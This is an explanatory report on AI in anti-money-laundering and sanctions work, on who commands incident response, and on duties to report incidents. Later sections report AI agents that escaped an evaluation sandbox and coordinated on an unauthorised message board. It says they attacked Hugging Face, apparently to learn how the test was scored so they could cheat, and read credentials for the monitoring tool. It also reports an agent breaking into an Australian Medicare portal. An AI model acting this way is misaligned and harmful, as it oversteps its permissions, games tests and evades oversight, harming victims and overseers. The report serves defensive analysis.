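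Some public evidence suggests that AI can improve detection. In Project Hertha (2025), the Bank of England and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, tested models that analyse payments across a whole payment system. The models' findings helped banks identify 12% more illicit accounts than they would have found on their own, and 26% more where the criminal behaviour was new. However, the project used synthetic data and did not test how safely models dismiss alerts. There is much less independent evidence on agents that close alerts in real banks, and the available figures come largely from vendors.

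Vendors usually quote accuracy, which is nearly meaningless here. If a bank gets 100,000 alerts a year and 4,000 of them should be reported, an agent that closed every alert would be 96% accurate and find no laundering.

A more careful agent closes 70,000 alerts, of which 350 deserved a report. It is correct on 99.5% of the alerts it closes, but it has discarded almost 9% of the cases the bank should have reported. The bank could easily miss this. If an investigator rechecks 200 closed alerts at random, the sample has a 37% chance of containing none of the 350. A sample of 600 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. At 30 minutes each, those 600 checks take 300 hours. If a human analyst spends 15 minutes closing an alert, the agent has saved 17,500 hours, so the bank has time for the larger sample.

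Even these checks measure only whether the agent agrees with investigators. Banks rarely find out whether a customer was laundering money, so they often train their models on what staff reported in the past. If analysts have always closed alerts about one kind of shell company, the model will probably learn to close them too.

Closing alerts is also the step where records matter most. FinCEN reasonably doesn't make people write up every innocent deposit, but an agent can log its reasons with almost no extra work. A bank should keep that log, along with the agent's version and the data it used, whether or not a regulator requires it. The agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but without the log a later reviewer can't even tell what information it had.

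The narrative is the part of a SAR that an investigator reads, so drafting it is more than clerical work. If a language model turns "the customer did not provide an invoice" into "the customer refused to provide an invoice", the caterer looks guilty of something she didn't do. The officer can catch that mistake only by checking the draft against the file. The bank must also control who sees the drafts. US rules generally prohibit sharing SARs with staff outside the country, which could rule out a vendor whose engineers abroad can read the drafts.

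### TD Bank

No model or analyst can rank, close or report a transaction that the monitoring system doesn't cover. TD Bank's American business pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiracy to commit money laundering and other crimes, and agreed to pay about $3 billion to US authorities. The case didn't involve AI. According to the US Justice Department, the bank had deliberately excluded several kinds of transaction from its automated monitoring, including most cheques and all domestic transfers between bank accounts on the ACH network. From January 2018 to April 2024, it didn't monitor about $18.3 trillion of transactions, or 92% of its transaction volume.

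For most transactions, the system therefore could not take the first step of producing an alert for an analyst to assess. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023.

Staff sometimes noticed suspicious activity anyway. In February 2021, after one network had bought more than $1 million in bank cheques with cash in a single day, a branch employee asked how that was not money laundering. A back-office colleague replied, "oh it 100% is." But the bank had also told branches to stop sending internal reports about certain suspicious customers, which removed the only trigger that didn't depend on the software.

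Senior managers also had repeated warnings about the monitoring programme from regulators and the bank's own auditors, yet the bank made no material changes to its monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022. Executives had imposed what staff called a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget was not supposed to grow. A better first analyst or a braver reporting officer could have caught individual launderers, but only someone with authority over the budget could fix the monitoring. Two TD companies pleaded guilty, but neither plea made an individual executive answer for the budget. Prosecutors had also charged two bank insiders over the laundering schemes.

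An auditor could find TD's gap by listing the types of transactions the system didn't monitor. An AI agent could create a similar gap that is harder to find, because every transaction would appear to be monitored while the agent closed every alert of one type.

### Which rules cover the software?

On 17 April 2026, the OCC (2026) and the other federal bank regulators withdrew a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering compliance. The statement covered how to categorise monitoring systems, avoid duplicate tests and update systems quickly. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies did not replace it. The non-binding guidance in SR 26-2 now applies to any of these models that meet its definition.

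The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of a regulation that applies to banks from 10 July 2027, allows automated and AI decisions on conditions. It requires "meaningful human intervention" when a firm decides to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone without an account, or to increase or reduce its checks on a customer. The customer can get an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicion report.

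| What the software does | Does SR 26-2 cover it? | Does Article 76 require human intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Raises alerts using a fixed rule | Probably not | No |
| Ranks alerts with a complex statistical model | Yes | No |
| Closes alerts as an AI agent | No | Probably not |
| Drafts a report with generative AI | No | No |
| Ends a customer's account | Depends on the software | Yes |

Neither set of rules requires a person to look at an alert before an agent closes it. Under the EU rule, a bank could argue that closing one alert leaves its checks on the customer unchanged. That argument would be much weaker if the agent suppressed every alert about the customer, since this would in effect reduce the checks. A temporary freeze on an existing customer's account isn't clearly on the EU's list either, although Article 22 of the GDPR may apply.

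FinCEN also proposed a rule in April 2026 to reform the programmes themselves. A bank with a properly designed programme would generally face enforcement or major supervisory action only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. In deciding on such action, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank uses AI or other innovative tools that demonstrate the programme's effectiveness, according to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Two Republican members of Congress, French Hill and Warren Davidson, want the final rule to go further and fully allow AI throughout these programmes, because criminals are using new technology too (Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026)).

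The proposal might not have protected TD. FinCEN (2026) wrote that it did not want to permit "paper programs", and gave the example of a bank that keeps treating an activity as low-risk after its tests show it is high-risk. The credit for AI is harder to defend unless examiners ask for evidence that the programme is effective, because the number of alerts a bank's agent closed shows only a saving. The proposal would also tell auditors not to substitute their subjective judgement for the bank's, but they could still recheck a random sample of closed alerts, which is about as objective as such a test can be.

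In July the Federal Reserve proposed a rule to match FinCEN's. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), from late October, mentions no final version of the FinCEN rule. FinCEN's proposed rule would take effect 12 months after the agency issues the final text (Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*). Large penalties have continued. In August FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act.

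### Accounts closed without a reason

TD's penalty gives other banks a strong reason to avoid customers who generate alerts. A bank that keeps a launderer may pay billions, while one that closes an honest caterer's account loses a small customer who may never learn why. AI could make this worse by making reports easier to write, because a bank that treats several reports about a customer as grounds for closing her account would reach that number sooner. The reports may even describe the same unchanged pattern, since banks that follow FinCEN's old suggestion file again about every 90 days while suspicious activity continues. FinCEN has made clear, though, that banks need not conduct a separate review after each report.

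FinCEN wants its new rule to ensure that banks close accounts because of genuine risks and the facts of each case. But it has also proposed changes to the rules on customer checks that could lead cautious banks to close accounts for other reasons. The changes would expressly let banks ask about the immigration and employment status of a company's owners, and Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) warns that firms may struggle with how to react to the answers.

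US banks may now tell a customer that they closed her account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity, but they don't have to. They also don't have to keep the account open while she disputes the closure, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures*. Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that the explanation should be mandatory.

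She is right, but the duty to give reasons would have to apply to every closure. If banks were excused whenever they had filed a SAR, their silence would reveal the SAR. The bank would explain which transactions raised concern without mentioning any report. "Suspicious activity" alone would be useless to the caterer, whereas "three cash deposits followed by a transfer to Italy" would let her send the invoice. A real launderer would also learn something from that explanation. The bank can limit this by withholding the model's score and thresholds, and the police may sometimes need the explanation delayed.

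In Britain, payment firms must give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before they close an account opened since 28 April 2026. Exceptions to this rule, including one for suspected serious crime, are likely to cover many of the customers a laundering model flags. A senior reviewer who can see the whole file, including any report, should therefore approve each of these closures and be able to reverse it.

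### Sanctions can't wait 30 days

A SAR gives the authorities information and doesn't by itself require an American bank to stop the transaction. The bank can let the caterer's transfer go through and investigate for weeks. The police sometimes prefer this because freezing the account would alert the suspect, who might then disappear.

Sanctions law forbids the transaction itself. If a US bank holds money belonging to someone on the Treasury's list of blocked persons, it must freeze the money at once, whatever the amount. It then has 10 business days to report the freeze to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs the sanctions. The bank can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know whose money it was. Once the bank has sent a payment, an investigation can't undo the breach and probably won't recover the money.

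Most name matches are false, because many innocent people share a name with someone on the sanctions list. The bank holds the payment while an analyst compares dates of birth and addresses, and a sanctions officer decides the doubtful cases. The bank can tell the customer about a freeze, and she can ask OFAC to release money frozen by mistake. She therefore has a better chance to object than the subject of a SAR, which is secret, but she may go without her money in the meantime.

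Instant euro transfers must arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time for an analyst to review them. The EU therefore tells banks to check their own customers against its sanctions list at least once a day instead of screening each transfer against it. Where banks still screen payments, they can let an AI agent hold any payment, because a person can release it later. Letting the agent release payments is riskier, so the bank could allow it only when a verified fact, such as a different date of birth, rules out the match. Every other match would go to the sanctions officer, and the bank would hold the payment until she answers.

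## Who leads the response when AI is involved in a security incident?

Security staff often can't wait for approval the way a bank can hold a payment until its sanctions officer answers, because an attacker who controls one server may control ten by the time a manager responds. When an incident involves AI, defenders may be using it to detect and contain an attack, or the organisation's own AI system may be causing the harm. In its draft Cyber AI Profile from December 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly distinguishes between using AI for defence and securing the AI systems an organisation runs.

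When AI helps the defenders, a false alarm may make them disconnect something people need. When an AI system is the source of harm, stopping it is often less disruptive, especially if it is only running a test. But the people who understand the system best usually want it to keep running.

### Who may stop what

NIST's main guidance on incident response is Special Publication 800-61. Revision 3, from April 2025, makes incident response part of an organisation's everyday risk management. It says senior leaders may keep the decision on drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service. They can also delegate that decision, and should do so for fast attacks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework asks organisations to assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating an AI system that isn't behaving as intended.

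Neither document specifies which role should hold which power, so the following allocation is a suggestion. The first four rows apply in both situations, and the next two apply when the organisation's own AI is the problem.

| Action | Who may order it | Whom they must consult first |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an ordinary laptop or server | Security software or the analyst on duty | Nobody |
| Isolate a machine that someone's safety depends on | Incident commander | Whoever runs the affected work, such as a senior nurse |
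| Shut down a customer service for up to four hours | Incident commander | The service's owner |
| Keep it down for longer | Chief executive or a named deputy | Incident commander, service owner, counsel |
| Stop one AI agent or test run | Analyst on duty | Nobody |
| Stop every copy of a model | Incident commander | The model's owner, if customers depend on it |
| Restart a service or model that caused harm | A named executive outside the team that runs it | Security, AI safety and counsel |

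An organisation has to grant these powers before an incident. An analyst who isn't sure she's allowed to disconnect a server will ask for permission first, because her managers are more likely to blame her for an unnecessary outage than for a slow response. The policy should also protect staff who stop something in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

### The incident commander and the executives

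The idea of a single commander comes from the Incident Command System, which Californian fire services developed in the 1970s after several agencies had struggled to coordinate at the same fires. In a cyberattack, the commander sets priorities, assigns tasks, orders containment and makes sure someone logs each decision, but she shouldn't repair servers herself.

The chief information security officer (CISO) runs security all year, appoints incident commanders and agrees on their powers with the chief executive. In a large incident, the CISO should usually let someone else command, because executives will want constant updates from the CISO, and the CISO may have made some of the decisions that let the attacker in.

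Counsel advises on preserving evidence and on whom the organisation must notify. A lawyer should be able to block a few actions, such as paying a ransom to a group that may be under sanctions or entering another company's systems to chase an attacker, but shouldn't be able to stop responders from isolating a server. Counsel often hires the outside investigators, which can bring their report under legal privilege, though a US court made the bank Capital One hand over such a report in 2020.

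The communications team writes public statements from facts the commander has confirmed, and has no say in containment. The chief executive makes any decision that exceeds the commander's limits, and can overrule or replace her. But he shouldn't give orders directly to her technicians, because they would then have two bosses. If he cancels a containment order, the log should record his name and reasons.

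### A severity scale

The commander's powers should depend on how serious the incident is. The US government has a national scale from 0 to 5, but it measures effects on the country, so a small hospital's worst night might rank quite low. An organisation needs its own scale, such as this one:

| Level | An attack that AI helps to detect | An AI system causing harm | Who leads | Contain within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
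| Low | Malware on one laptop | An agent tries to open a forbidden website and fails | Analyst on duty | One shift |
| Moderate | A stolen password that opens one mailbox | An agent reaches the internet without permission | Senior analyst | 1 hour |
| High | An intruder controls a server with customer data | Agents gain administrator rights or secretly coordinate | Incident commander | 30 minutes |
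| Critical | An attack spreads between a hospital's servers | Agents enter another organisation's systems | Incident commander, who informs the chief executive | At once |

Staff should rate an incident's severity by its worst plausible explanation until they can rule that explanation out. Anyone should be able to raise the rating, but only the incident commander should lower it.

### A hospital server at 3 a.m.

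Suppose an AI tool notices at 3 a.m. that a hospital server is sending files to an unfamiliar address and logging in to other servers. It estimates a 20% chance of an attack and proposes disconnecting the server. Waking the people who know what the server does will take half an hour. If the attack is real, it has a 25% chance of spreading in that time, which would cost the hospital $6 million. Waiting therefore costs 0.2 × 0.25 × $6 million, or $300,000 on average. (All these figures are invented.)

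The cost of disconnecting depends on the server. If it handles appointments, disconnecting it over a false alarm costs $60,000. A real attack would force the hospital to disconnect it anyway, so with an 80% chance of a false alarm, disconnecting early costs an average of 0.8 × $60,000, or $48,000. If the server holds the medication charts for intensive care, disconnecting it without warning could harm patients whether or not the attack is real. Suppose the hospital counts that as $1 million, though any such figure is crude.

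The hospital could also block the server's connections to the internet and other servers but let the wards keep using it. If this removes 90% of the risk of spread and causes $2,000 of disruption, its average cost is $32,000.

| First step | Appointments server | Medication charts server |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect at once | $48,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Do nothing for half an hour | $300,000 | $300,000 |
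| Block its other connections, then investigate | $32,000 | $32,000 |

The partial block is the cheapest first step for both servers. If it isn't available, the hospital should disconnect the appointments server if the chance of an attack is above about 4%, but the charts server only if the chance is above about 67%. The tool's estimate isn't enough to make that decision, since someone also has to know what each server does.

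The first steps should be easy to reverse, so nobody should wipe the server yet. Besides blocking connections, staff can suspend the suspicious account, check that the attacker can't reach the backups, and save a copy of the server's memory as evidence. Nurses can print the medication charts in case the server fails. Even the partial block could stop laboratory results from arriving, so the hospital has to find out in the daytime which connections the wards need.

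The tool can apply the partial block by itself, under a rule that the CISO and the medical director approved beforehand. The analyst on duty then checks the evidence and can disconnect the appointments server on her own authority. For the charts server, she calls the incident commander, who asks the senior clinician on site how long the wards can work on paper. The clinician could delay the disconnection until the charts are printed, but not indefinitely. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, the block stays and the wards keep their access. But if the analyst can see the attacker encrypting files, she should disconnect the server while a colleague phones the wards.

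A ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service, the HSE, shows how damaging slow escalation can be. On 13 May 2021, an antivirus provider warned the HSE's security staff about unhandled threats, some of them six days old, on at least 16 systems. The servers were restarted, but nobody treated the warning as a major incident. Attackers launched the ransomware early the next morning. The HSE shut down all its IT systems and took about four months to restore all its servers. In its review for the HSE, the accounting firm PwC found that no single senior person was responsible for cybersecurity.

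### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The AI agents taking the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that shared an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

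OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents' activity earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted security staff to agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

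On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal software service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control over it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the security holes it had found and put a rebuilt version online. Responders had found a message board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the people leading the response didn't know about it or understand its significance.

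On the severity scale above, the agents' secret coordination on 27 June would have been a high-level incident, and responders would have had 30 minutes to contain it. This assessment benefits from hindsight, and stopping that one run might not have prevented the later attack.

OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber evaluations on 7 July looks like the most important one, because METR traces the attack to ExploitGym runs launched from that day on. On 6 July, the rebuilt service had rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, presumably by agents. OpenAI's timeline doesn't show whether anyone noticed these attempts before the evaluations resumed. Early on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

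Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, proposes a stricter test for a restart. The organisation would need evidence that it had fixed the cause of the problem, and would have to confirm the fix by attacking the new boundary under supervision. If it closes only the holes that agents have already used, they can look for another, as they did here.

### Who detected the attack, and who traced it

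Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, 11 July, and took 7,677 actions that day, or about one every 11 seconds. If a responder had needed 40 minutes to reach an executive, the agents could have taken more than 200 actions in that time.

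Hugging Face first detected the attack itself, using software that sorts security alerts with a language model, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several security systems produced signals during the attack, but the company underrated their seriousness. The agents' activity ended on 13 July after the security team cut their network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had been a weak point.

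Hugging Face then tried to investigate by sending the attack logs to commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A security team that relies on a commercial model in effect lets the vendor block part of its response, so it should test the model on real attack data before an incident.

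When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, 5:03 on a Sunday morning at its San Francisco headquarters. Responders linked the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. An organisation should therefore keep its stop controls on separate systems that the agents can't reach.

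On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two because of the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

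### Who ordered the stops, and who approved the restarts

OpenAI's technical report gives times to the minute, but its account of the response names nobody who ordered containment.

| Date in July 2026 | Decision | Who made it, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Take the compromised service offline | "OpenAI" |
| 7 | Resume cyber evaluations | Not stated |
| 19 | Begin stopping ExploitGym runs | "Incident responders" |
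| 20 | Block ExploitGym from running at all | "OpenAI" |
| By 23 | Shut down the family of models mainly responsible | Not stated |
| 25 | Stop all training and use of the main model and its derivatives | "OpenAI" |

The company wrote that teams "reported regularly" to executive leadership, but it didn't say which executive could overrule them. It also didn't say how much of the delay on 19 July was spent investigating and how much, if any, was spent waiting for permission. The difference matters because responders who were still investigating may have needed better tools, while responders who were waiting needed stop authority in advance.

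The shutdown was also incomplete at first. On 29 July, six days after staff reported that all work involving the model family had stopped, OpenAI found another version and shut it down. An incident commander can stop every copy of a model only if someone keeps a complete list of where it is running.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued after that, but the largest planned runs stayed on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The incident was one reason for caution, and another was early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

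On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large run that it had held back while it set higher standards for the training environment, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The main reports on the incident came out before the restart, so they can't include who approved it.

Outside investigators haven't filled these gaps, so the public knows far more about the agents' actions than about the managers' decisions. METR's agreed scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

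### OpenAI's new stop rule

OpenAI acknowledges that its escalation failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of them "should have triggered an earlier response". The company has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

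On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. A new rule is already in effect for the most severe alerts from software that monitors the models' written reasoning. If on-call staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a fallback that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

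OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. The monitoring software existed before July, but OpenAI wasn't running it on these evaluations. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

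Raftari recommends that every high-risk evaluation have a named incident commander who can pause related runs across all teams. He also suggests comparing the least time an agent would need to do harm with the time staff need to notice and stop it. Both ideas are sensible, but he presents the benefit of central command as a hypothesis and hasn't tested it. A company could test it by running drills with and without a commander.

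### Anthropic's July disclosures

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into real organisations' systems in three incidents during security tests. A misconfigured test environment, supplied by another company, gave the models internet access although their instructions described an offline simulation. According to Raftari, this meant they didn't have to break out of anything. One model published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use.

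Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal evaluations too. The incidents raise a question about who is in command that OpenAI's did not, because one company supplied the model and another supplied the environment. Their contract should name someone at each company who can stop a test without asking the other company.

Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test sessions to find such incidents but missed a fourth, from January, because the review left out some sessions. It disclosed that incident in September and brought in METR to investigate. Before a company declares an incident over, someone should have to confirm in writing that the list of sessions under review was complete.

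## When must an incident be reported outside the organisation?

An organisation may have to report an incident to a regulator, its investors or the people affected while responders are still containing it. Most first reports are due within hours or days. That time usually runs from when someone in the organisation becomes aware of a breach, classifies it as major or decides that investors would care about it, not from the incident itself. If information is slow to reach the people who make these judgements, the organisation can report weeks after the incident and still meet its deadline.

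### Seven reporting duties

| Duty | What starts the clock | First deadline | Who receives the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (companies listed in the US) | The company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material | 4 business days | Investors, through a public filing | In effect since December 2023 |
| NIS2 (EU organisations in sectors such as energy and health) | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | National cyber response team or authority | National laws were due by October 2024, and many were late |
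| DORA (EU financial firms) | Classification of an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after awareness | Financial regulator | In effect since January 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Awareness of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | In effect since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (providers of high-risk systems) | A link, or probable link, between the system and a serious incident | Immediately, and at most 15 days after awareness (10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure) | Market surveillance authority | Probably no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 |
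| California's SB 53 (developers of the largest AI models) | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour notice | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (similar developers) | The developer concludes, or reasonably believes, that a critical safety incident has happened | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

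In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches that are likely to put people at high risk. The proposal would also reword Article 22.

European data protection authorities consider an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation before that point, but they expect it to start promptly. The GDPR, NIS2 and the AI Act all let an organisation send an incomplete first report and fill in the details later, so missing facts rarely justify delaying the first report.

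The SEC's rule leaves the most to judgement because the company must decide whether the incident is material. Under a 1976 Supreme Court decision, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Relevant factors include the size of the loss, lost customers, lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. The company must decide without unreasonable delay after it discovers the incident. When the SEC adopted the rule, it gave the example of a company causing unreasonable delay by deliberately postponing a meeting of the board committee that decides on materiality.

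A materiality test protects investors, so it can miss incidents that seriously harm other people. A break-in that exposes 500 customers' addresses to a violent gang might cost a large bank almost nothing.

The first four duties in the table fall mainly on the organisation whose own systems or data were compromised. The other three fall on AI companies, but only when the harm or danger is serious. In California, for example, a critical safety incident must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. New York's amended Act follows California's closely. A company whose AI agent breaks into somebody else's website and injures nobody may therefore have no duty to report under any of the seven.

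### One break-in, three clocks

Suppose an intruder takes over the AI customer service agent of a bank that operates in the EU and is listed in New York. The bank has to follow DORA, the GDPR and the SEC's rule.

| Time | What happens inside the bank | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | An analyst confirms that someone has broken in | DORA's outer limit: Tuesday, 9:00 |
| Monday, 15:00 | Her team finds that the intruder copied 200,000 customers' records | GDPR notice: Thursday, 15:00 |
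| Monday, 20:00 | The incident commander classifies the incident as major | DORA's first notice: midnight that night |
| Friday, 12:00 | Executives and lawyers decide that the incident is material | Form 8-K: the following Thursday |

Suppose the analyst's finding sits in a queue until Wednesday at 9:00, when the commander reads it and immediately classifies the incident as major. DORA's outer limit has passed, but when a firm classifies an incident late, the rules still allow four hours from classification. The first notice is due at 13:00 on Wednesday, 37 hours later than before. The regulator may well ask why classification took two days, but the bank can show it met the four-hour deadline.

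The GDPR reporting period may not have started either, because nobody has checked what the intruder took. The executives can't judge materiality until someone tells them about the break-in, so the public filing will probably be late too. A bank can limit these delays by logging when any employee first records a reasonable suspicion, and requiring that employee to tell the incident commander and a lawyer within an hour. It should measure its own speed from that log entry, even if the law allows a later start.

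An incident without an intruder may trigger fewer duties. The faulty update in the earlier example wrongly froze thousands of accounts, and the bank might have had to report the incident under DORA, which covers failures as well as attacks. Item 1.05 wouldn't apply because it covers only unauthorised events. The GDPR duty probably wouldn't apply to the freezes themselves. Article 73 wouldn't apply either, because the AI Act's high-risk list leaves out systems that detect financial fraud.

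### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of its public models. It asked an agent running on the model to research medical spending in Australia. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the successor to the department behind Robodebt, runs the portal. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

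The agent got in at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials. The company told Information Age that the agent had obtained material including aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

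No one in the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack in July had prompted the company to search its records of past tests. OpenAI's security team had documented the portal incident by 12 August, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August.

OpenAI then waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, which it did by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. About a week earlier, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI had by then known about the breach for about three weeks, though the meeting doesn't show that Altman himself knew.

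The email described a "security vulnerability", said that an OpenAI model had used it, and offered a briefing with evidence. But people who sort such an inbox mostly expect warnings about flaws that somebody might exploit, and this was a company reporting its own break-in. A phone call to the agency's head of security would have been harder to misread.

Staff first saw the message at 2:12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, during a daily sweep of the inbox. They began checking the flaw on Monday, although the agency has a 24-hour security operations centre. That day the chief information security officer gave other technology executives an initial warning, and work to secure the portal was under way. On Tuesday 15 September the agency confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical cyber agency.

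The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach on about 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. That was a long delay for the coordinator, whose job includes organising the government's response to major incidents. Meanwhile, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September, Australian time.

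| Stage | Dates | Delay | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours | Services Australia |
| First reading to confirmed flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia |
| Confirmed flaw to central offices | 15 to about 19 September | 4 days | Australian agencies |
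| Central offices to public announcement | About 19 to 24 September | 5 days | Australian government |

The sequence took about 97 days. For the first 54, apparently nobody at OpenAI or in Australia knew anything had happened, which is a failure of detection. Slow escalation explains the next 38 days, from OpenAI's internal record to when the central offices found out. OpenAI accounts for about three quarters of that time and the Australian agencies for the rest.

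Information Age reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public. In September Albanese had named three sites besides the Medicare portal, and Marles had described the activity on those three as normal use of public information. The first official account of an incident is often incomplete, which matters when a company promises to wait until it has all the facts.

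### Would any existing duty have helped?

OpenAI would have had to give notice by 15 August under a 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August, or by 27 August under California's 15-day limit, two weeks before the email. But the breach as publicly described doesn't seem to meet California's definition, because nobody was hurt and the agent bypassed the portal's controls rather than OpenAI's.

The nearest existing rule is probably in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it promise to tell the EU's AI Office within five days when one of their models is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Even if the code had covered this unreleased model, the report would have gone only to that office. Reports under California's rule go to a state agency. Neither rule would have required the company to tell Services Australia that its website had a security flaw, so a reporting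 law should require companies to notify the victim as well as the regulator.

Confidential reports also leave the public with little to check. The Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, citing NBC News, reports in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* that California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. Under SB 53, incident reports go to the state and are exempt from public records requests, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI missed a deadline. But outsiders can't tell which of the remaining incidents the company reported to anyone.

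### Is it better to report early and be wrong?

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and that it should also have used the right channels.

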